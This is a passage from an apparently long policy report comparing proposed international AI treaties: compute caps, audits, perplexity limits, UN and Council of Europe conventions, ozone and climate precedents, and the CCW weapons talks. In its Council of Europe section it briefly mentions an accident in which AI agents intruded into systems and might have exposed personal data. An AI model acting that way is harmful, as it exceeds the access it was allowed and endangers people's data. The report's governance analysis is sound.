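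### Restricted research and responses to violations

A compute cap does not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with less compute. The agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would allow training outside monitored facilities. It also restricts work on improving AI chips and the ways they are made. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

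Inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips, so they would have to interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI, and that such a project would be hard to detect.

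If one party suspected another of a violation, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then call for sanctions, require more monitoring or make the state give up hardware. It could also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A state that took such action would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

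The draft would also let parties take protective actions against states that never joined, but the legal basis for this is doubtful. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state outside it. The threat would be least credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because bombing their data centres could start a nuclear war.

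Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe one possible sequence, without dates:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification.
2. They exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
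3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

In two later stages, the world would use the halt to solve the safety problems and eventually build superintelligence safely. The first two steps resemble Cold War confidence-building and would require little sacrifice. But the longer these steps took, the more chips governments would have to find and the less computing power a dangerous model would need.

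### A treaty that would let development continue after an audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a less drastic arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would allow training above a compute threshold as long as auditors were satisfied with the model and its developer. The proposal leaves the threshold to national AI safety institutes, which would choose the number, decide how to calculate it and revise it as research advanced.

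The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with at least some access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and governance, including whether staff take safety seriously. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, and inspectors would track chips and visit data centres.

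The proposal grew out of a survey of earlier proposals, which differ mainly in their thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a UN treaty with a very low threshold, while Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency, with the United States and China as the first priority and the European Union next. The table below compares their figures with those of Trager and colleagues and two domestic rules.

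| Proposal or law | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | International regulation |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train models; above 2.5 × 10^25, nobody may |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | The developer needs a national licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Further development depends on tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law classes the model as a systemic risk |
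| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must report to the government |

The highest of the four proposed thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest. On the 16 chips in the earlier example, a training run of 10^21 FLOP would take less than two days and one of 10^25 about fifty years. PauseAI would also count a model's parameters and cover any model that its developer expected to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The group admits that this is hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

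The Conditional Treaty's weak point is the audit. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report a dispute over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that a failure would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet show how a model reaches its conclusions. If regulators applied this stricter standard honestly today, the Conditional Treaty might halt as much development as MIRI's agreement.

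The treaty also relies on governments to restrain their own companies. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, which creates the same trust problem as certification by country. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

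Both treaties depend on a link between compute and capability that weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that it falls to about a sixth. According to the research group Epoch AI, researchers make such estimates by comparing the trend in models' abilities with the compute used to train them, then working out how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

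If the yearly gain is *g*, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^24 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows the result for both estimates and how long 16 unmonitored chips would take to perform that much computation.

| Years from now | Compute needed, threefold gain | Time on 16 chips | Compute needed, sixfold gain | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 10^24 | 5 years |
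| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |

The required compute drops below the monitored threshold in about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate. Anyone with 16 chips could then lawfully, and without telling inspectors, train a model as capable as those the agreement originally banned.

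The cap has probably loosened a good deal already. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the strict threshold. By December 2026, an equally capable model would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute required falls threefold a year, or 1.3 × 10^23 if it falls sixfold, so the agreement would allow developers to train one with the inspectors' approval. Scher and colleagues expected some loosening and set the threshold low partly to leave room for it.

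A treaty that capped training at 10^26 FLOP, President Biden's threshold, would be much too loose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many used far less. But neither statement shows that Anthropic could have trained these models within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

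MIRI's main answer to this problem is the restriction on research. The list of approved techniques would also keep new methods out of monitored training runs. The technical body would test the resulting models for rising abilities and could then propose lower thresholds. Progress would slow if governments stopped large experiments and the publication of research, so the table overstates how much the cap would loosen under a treaty that worked.

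A halt that may last decades needs research to slow almost to nothing. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to twofold, the compute needed for a banned ability would still fall a hundredfold in less than seven years. Lowering the cluster limit to compensate would soon become impractical, because at the sixfold rate the limit would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if such trends continued, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable.

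Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Scher and colleagues also assumed in designing the agreement that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research themselves. If existing models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as what anyone trained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI itself, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

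The Conditional Treaty leaves it to the institutes that set its threshold to lower it as training needs less compute, which they would have to do often. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it halves about every four and a half months. A threshold that states reviewed once a year, as Miotti and Wasil suggest, would be six times too high by the time of the review. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. Each reduction would bring more developers under audit, including smaller companies and universities.

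### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

A limit on what a model can do would avoid part of this problem, because a developer with a more efficient training method would reach the limit sooner. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

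The yardstick comes from an essay published eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the word fragment that actually comes next:

Loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values are better for both measures. Developers measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

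OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can evidently matter a great deal, so a limit would need precise measurement.

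A treaty limit on pretraining loss would need regular review. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If negotiators set a limit 0.05 below OpenAI's current loss, the company would reach it in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

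One clear advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is much better than compute for this reason, but is unsure whether it is exactly the right measure.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he raised three objections. His first was that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capabilities. Lorica gives a larger gap for o3, which scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

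Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Each company already measures loss on its own code, so their figures are not comparable. A company might also leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later, which would make the pretrained model look weaker than the finished one. To prevent this, a treaty body would need a secret test of its own and access to each model before and after the later training.

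The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the delay to find better training methods. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and developers would probably put more effort into later training if pretraining were capped.

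MIRI's compute limits do not have this loophole, because they cover reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. A treaty could therefore combine a limit on perplexity with a limit on the compute used after pretraining.

For now, the OpenAI proposal is a plan for companies. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had set it back against competitors. According to The Rupture Brief, their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, whereas Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Without outside checks, a company would have to trust its competitors' reports of their own scores.

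### The price of a halt and the case against it

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge their agreement's drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could also leak sensitive information. The agreement forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site and requires them to report only relevant information. But the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, which would give developers in other countries good reason to object.

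They also accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing and monitors researchers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several governments, would help most in countries that already have independent courts.

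Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such drastic measures are unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, and that limits on who can build it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that resilience may not be enough against some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, because they are cheap to carry out and hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better AI for a time before defenders have repaired their systems.

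Other critics accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the research needed to make its successors safe. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still pursues it. Scher and colleagues consider this approach a gamble, because an early system might be too weak to solve the problem and a stronger one might already be unsafe to rely on.

The objection that states could not agree on or enforce such a treaty is harder to answer. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think that rivalry between the major powers and slow ratification rule out a treaty in the near future, and who would start with non-binding agreements. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will did not yet exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version of their paper the following July. They expect the political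 will to appear once leaders understand the risk.

Enforcement would be easiest against large data centres and hardest against small clusters and secret research. A state could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. According to the paper, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

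## A UN framework convention on AI

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would put limits, inspections and penalties into a single text. A framework convention would leave most of these to later protocols, which each state could accept or refuse. Singapore raised the idea of such a treaty for AI at the UN in September 2026, a few days after leaders from twenty countries called for control of frontier models.

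### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

Finland and Norway led the leaders' statement of 21 September. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
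2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

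The third demand goes further towards regulating capabilities than anything in the Paris Declaration, but it is only a request that states explore the idea. The Call sets no threshold, opens no negotiation and binds nobody, including the leaders who signed it. Press coverage made the Call sound stronger. Garekar (2026) described it in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* as a call for binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the text.

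The first 22 signatories included both the president and the prime minister of Finland. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. The list remained open to other leaders.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should keep every option open, and one of those he named was a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In his view, they might also need an institution to set technical standards, as the ITU and the IAEA do. At the Asia Society the day before, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", and mentioned the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as examples, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN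 convention on AI risks* (2026).

Balakrishnan told the Assembly it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He instead wants rigorous testing before deployment, ways to intervene when systems misbehave and "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do". Those limits could mean a cap on abilities or only a rule about which tasks people may hand over to a machine. The second reading fits the rest of his speech better.

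Singapore has not published a draft, but it has experience with large treaties. Its diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the end of the law of the sea negotiations, which ran from 1973 to 1982. That convention took another twelve years to enter into force.

Britain has chosen a different forum. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

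- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Compact has no agreed text, and none of the four guardrails limits a model's capabilities. The G20 has no founding treaty and cannot make law, so any agreement there would be a political promise. Its advantage is that the United States and China are both members. Britain also intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a delay in the G20 could hold up binding rules in Britain.

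### How the ozone treaties grew stronger

Of these proposals, only Singapore's is for a framework convention. The protection of the ozone layer is the best advertisement for the method.

Chemists had argued since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The parties promised to cooperate on research and share information, and they agreed on a procedure for adopting protocols, but the convention required no cuts in any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

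The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. These limits would not have saved the ozone layer, but the protocol and its later additions gave the parties four ways to go further.

Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panel has been especially useful, because its members know which industries can already manage without a chemical and which need more time.

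The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries that wanted to keep trading in CFCs a reason to join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them as well.

Some countries that the trade measures had not persuaded joined after they were offered funding. China and India refused to join until richer states agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund. Developing countries also received about ten extra years to make their cuts.

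The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, which binds every party six months after formal notice. They have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

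Every UN member has joined the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they agreed to control. In 2022, the protocol's scientists expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

### The same method applied to the climate

Governments copied the design of the ozone treaties for greenhouse gases. They negotiated the UN climate convention in about fifteen months and adopted it in May 1992. Industrial countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by the end of the decade. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding targets for industrial countries but none for developing countries. The targets averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

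The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The protocol could take effect only if its parties included industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so without the United States it needed Russia, which ratified in late 2004. In 2012 the parties agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020. These needed fresh ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

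The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with targets that each state sets for itself. States must report on their progress but have no legal duty to achieve their targets. This brought in nearly every country, although the United States has since left twice.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| First protocol with binding cuts adopted | September 1987 | December 1997 |
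| That protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| Time from convention to binding cuts in force | 3 years 9 months | 12 years 9 months |
| Way of tightening the cuts | Adjustment that binds all parties | Amendment that each party must ratify |
| Result | Controlled chemicals down by nearly 99 per cent | Fossil carbon dioxide up from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to nearly 38 billion in 2024 |

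Emissions might have risen faster without the climate treaties, and many rich countries have cut theirs. Still, the ozone and climate cases show that starting with a framework convention has little effect on whether a treaty succeeds. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, while CFCs were a small product line for a few chemical companies. The climate parties have also never agreed on a voting rule for their main decisions, so they work by consensus. An AI institution could have the same problem if its founders put off choosing a rule.

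### Whether AI meets the conditions of the ozone success

Few companies made CFCs when the ozone treaties were negotiated, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated at present. A handful of companies in two countries train the leading models, and one company in Taiwan makes most of their chips. The number of possible producers will grow, however, as training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute. Trained models can also be copied and moved easily, unlike CFC factories.

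Substitutes are harder to find for AI. DuPont and its competitors could develop other gases that cooled a refrigerator nearly as well and sell them at a higher price. A customer who pays for a model because it is more capable will not see a less capable one as a substitute. The comparison with refrigerants works better for particular abilities. If a developer could remove a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens and leave its other skills intact, the safer model would be a substitute for almost every customer. A protocol on that one ability would therefore have better prospects than a general cap, though it would need a test for whether users could restore the knowledge by further training.

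Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although measurable harm is often given as the reason the ozone treaties succeeded. The negotiators largely set the question aside, agreed on a partial cut, and tightened it once scientists had proof. Governments could do the same with AI. But ozone scientists knew which quantity to measure and could compare it with decades of records, whereas the UN panel on AI could give no probability for a severe loss of control.

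Air monitoring could also detect cheating without factory inspections. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases nothing they could sample.

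Industry support for limits on CFCs is only a partial precedent for AI. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It expected American rules anyway, and a treaty would impose the same costs on its foreign competitors. AI companies have a similar interest in common limits. Altman and Brockman said that pausing unilaterally had set OpenAI back, and they proposed limits for all developers. But DuPont had another product to sell, while an AI company that accepted a cap would give up the product its investors are paying for.

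CFCs also had little military value. A country could get cheaper refrigeration by cheating, but complying protected its own people from skin cancer. A government might expect cheating on an AI treaty to give it an advantage over its rivals, which would make it slower to trust them and more tempted to cheat.

### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already written one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, began the process in spring 2022. The negotiations took about two years and included the EU, states outside Europe, companies and civil society, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can join it.

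The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI aims to make activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Its parties must adopt or maintain measures to protect human dignity, provide adequate transparency and oversight, and ensure that someone is accountable for harm. They must also try to stop people from using AI to undermine elections or courts. The measures can vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm.

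These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would rely mainly on its own AI Act.

Article 3 contains three exemptions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

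Critics have attacked the exemptions and vague wording. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and argues that an unclear scope makes the law less predictable. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because the clause preserves existing human rights law, but each government decides what its security interests are. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious doubts about legal certainty and effective enforcement.

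For frontier models the research exemption matters more. Suppose Norway had ratified the convention before an American company trained Tern-3, the invented model, in a Norwegian data centre. The treaty would not have covered the training run, however large it was. After the model's release, Norway would have had to ensure transparency and accountability for its effects on people's rights, but the treaty would not have required anyone to measure whether Tern-3 could break into a power grid. Article 16 requires parties to consider a moratorium or ban, but only on particular uses of AI. An accident like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face might fall under the research exemption's exception for testing, if the intruding agents had exposed personal data.

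The convention is not yet in force, according to the latest entries in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Twenty states and the EU had signed it by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect three months after five parties ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so four more parties must ratify, at least three of them Council members.

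The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on capabilities. The protocol would have to accommodate the treaty's exemptions, and China would have little reason to join a treaty that a European human rights body had drafted without its involvement.

### A design that includes benefits as well as risks

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a broader design, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, two years before Singapore's speech. The paper, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, begins with three problems that may require international cooperation: achieving the benefits of AI and sharing them worldwide; reducing global risks, including the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control; and making decisions about advanced AI that people everywhere can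 accept as legitimate.

The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would state an objective and principles and create the bodies to run it. Supporting protocols would then deal with specific subjects. By including benefits, they give countries without frontier developers a reason to take part, much as the NPT offered help with civil nuclear energy. Balakrishnan similarly asked for all states to have a meaningful stake, and the leaders who signed the Call did not want new oversight to widen the gap in access to AI.

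The bargain is less attractive to the states that would supply the benefits. The United States and China would have to both accept limits and share technology, and the Moon Agreement, which had similar terms, failed to attract the leading space powers. Separate protocols might help, because a state could accept the one on risks and refuse the one on benefits. But if enough rich states did that, poorer countries would have little reason to stay.

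Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid convention. It would have a wide scope, but where states already agree on a subject, it would include specific duties and ways of carrying them out from the start. Incident reporting is a plausible candidate because the Call, the Paris Declaration and the plans for the Manchester Compact all include it. None of the three includes a cap on capabilities, so a cap is not a plausible candidate.

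### Whether a protocol could come soon enough

The obvious objection is that this method is too slow for AI. Even at the pace of the ozone treaties, binding limits would take effect three years and nine months after the convention. Over that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 60-fold if it dropped to a third each year, or more than 800-fold if it dropped to a sixth. A compute threshold set when the convention was adopted would be useless by the time it became law. At the pace of the climate treaties, a convention adopted in 2028 would lead to binding limits in about 2041.

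Supporters can reply that states need not finish the convention before starting on a protocol. CIGI describes its convention as "accompanied by" supporting protocols, and there are precedents for adopting both together. In 1976 the Mediterranean countries adopted the Barcelona Convention on marine pollution along with two protocols, one on dumping and one on emergencies. A state could join the convention only if it also accepted at least one of the protocols.

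The ozone negotiators also held parallel talks, hoping to adopt a protocol on CFCs along with the framework convention in Vienna in 1985. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on most spray cans, which they had already restricted, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, which suited its industry. They adopted the convention without the protocol and agreed to keep negotiating. The earlier work helped them finish the protocol only thirty months later. Parallel talks can therefore save time even when the first attempt fails, provided the disagreement is about the form of the limits. They would help much less if the main powers rejected any limit.

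States can also shorten the wait after adoption by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

An AI protocol would also need something like Montreal's adjustments to keep its thresholds current. Six months' notice would be tolerable. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in that time, so the parties could compensate by lowering each new threshold by the same factor. The voting rule would be harder to copy. It originally required a two-thirds majority that included parties accounting for at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. No single country consumed that much in 1987. The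 United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so the same rule applied to compute would give it a veto over every adjustment.

Negotiators could avoid this by counting states alone, but the United States would probably refuse to join. The vote would matter less if a first protocol required only incident reports and notice of large training runs. The governments that signed the Call could start drafting that protocol among themselves.

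## Weapons talks stopped by the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols, on weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties have spent twelve years discussing whether to add a sixth protocol, on AI. It would cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving that particular attack. In November 2026 most of the parties wanted to start negotiating the protocol, but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

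Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than frontier models, and the proposed rules mostly concern how armed forces use them. The talks still matter for a treaty on AI capabilities because its negotiators would also have to choose a decision rule and would need many of the same military powers to agree.

### Twelve years of talks

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its members speak for their governments, unlike those of the UN scientific panel on AI. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group, which affirm that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and add little to existing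 law.

In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). That wording let delegates work on a text without first settling whether it would be binding. They had until the November 2026 review conference to finish.

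In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft that delegates revised from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Delegates accepted the wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could accept a paragraph for two years and still reject it in the last week.

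The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of any discussion of ethics (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The report kept the description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. It recommended that the review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

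### How one objection blocks a text

At a CCW meeting, the chair puts a draft on the screen, and any delegation can ask for changes. If others disagree, the disputed words go into square brackets beside the alternative. The text cannot pass until the brackets are removed, so a delegation can give way on disputed words in exchange for something else it wants. At the end, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and the decision is adopted if nobody does. A single objection blocks it, even if the other 127 delegations are in favour.

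Under the consensus rule, a delegation can block a proposal without arguing against it, by saying that its government has not told it to agree. In November, Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other diplomats can answer an argument, but they can do little about a government that has not replied.

The deadline also favoured Russia. The expert group's mandate was ending, and the talks would stop without a new decision. The states that wanted a treaty needed a text by the end of the week. Russia saw no need for new rules and could accept none, so the majority made most of the concessions.

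A state can also block a CCW meeting before its formal work begins, because the parties must first settle the agenda and rules by consensus. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would confirm the rules for the 2024 annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers, so delegates met informally. In 2025 the parties shortened the annual meeting to avoid similar trouble. It lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

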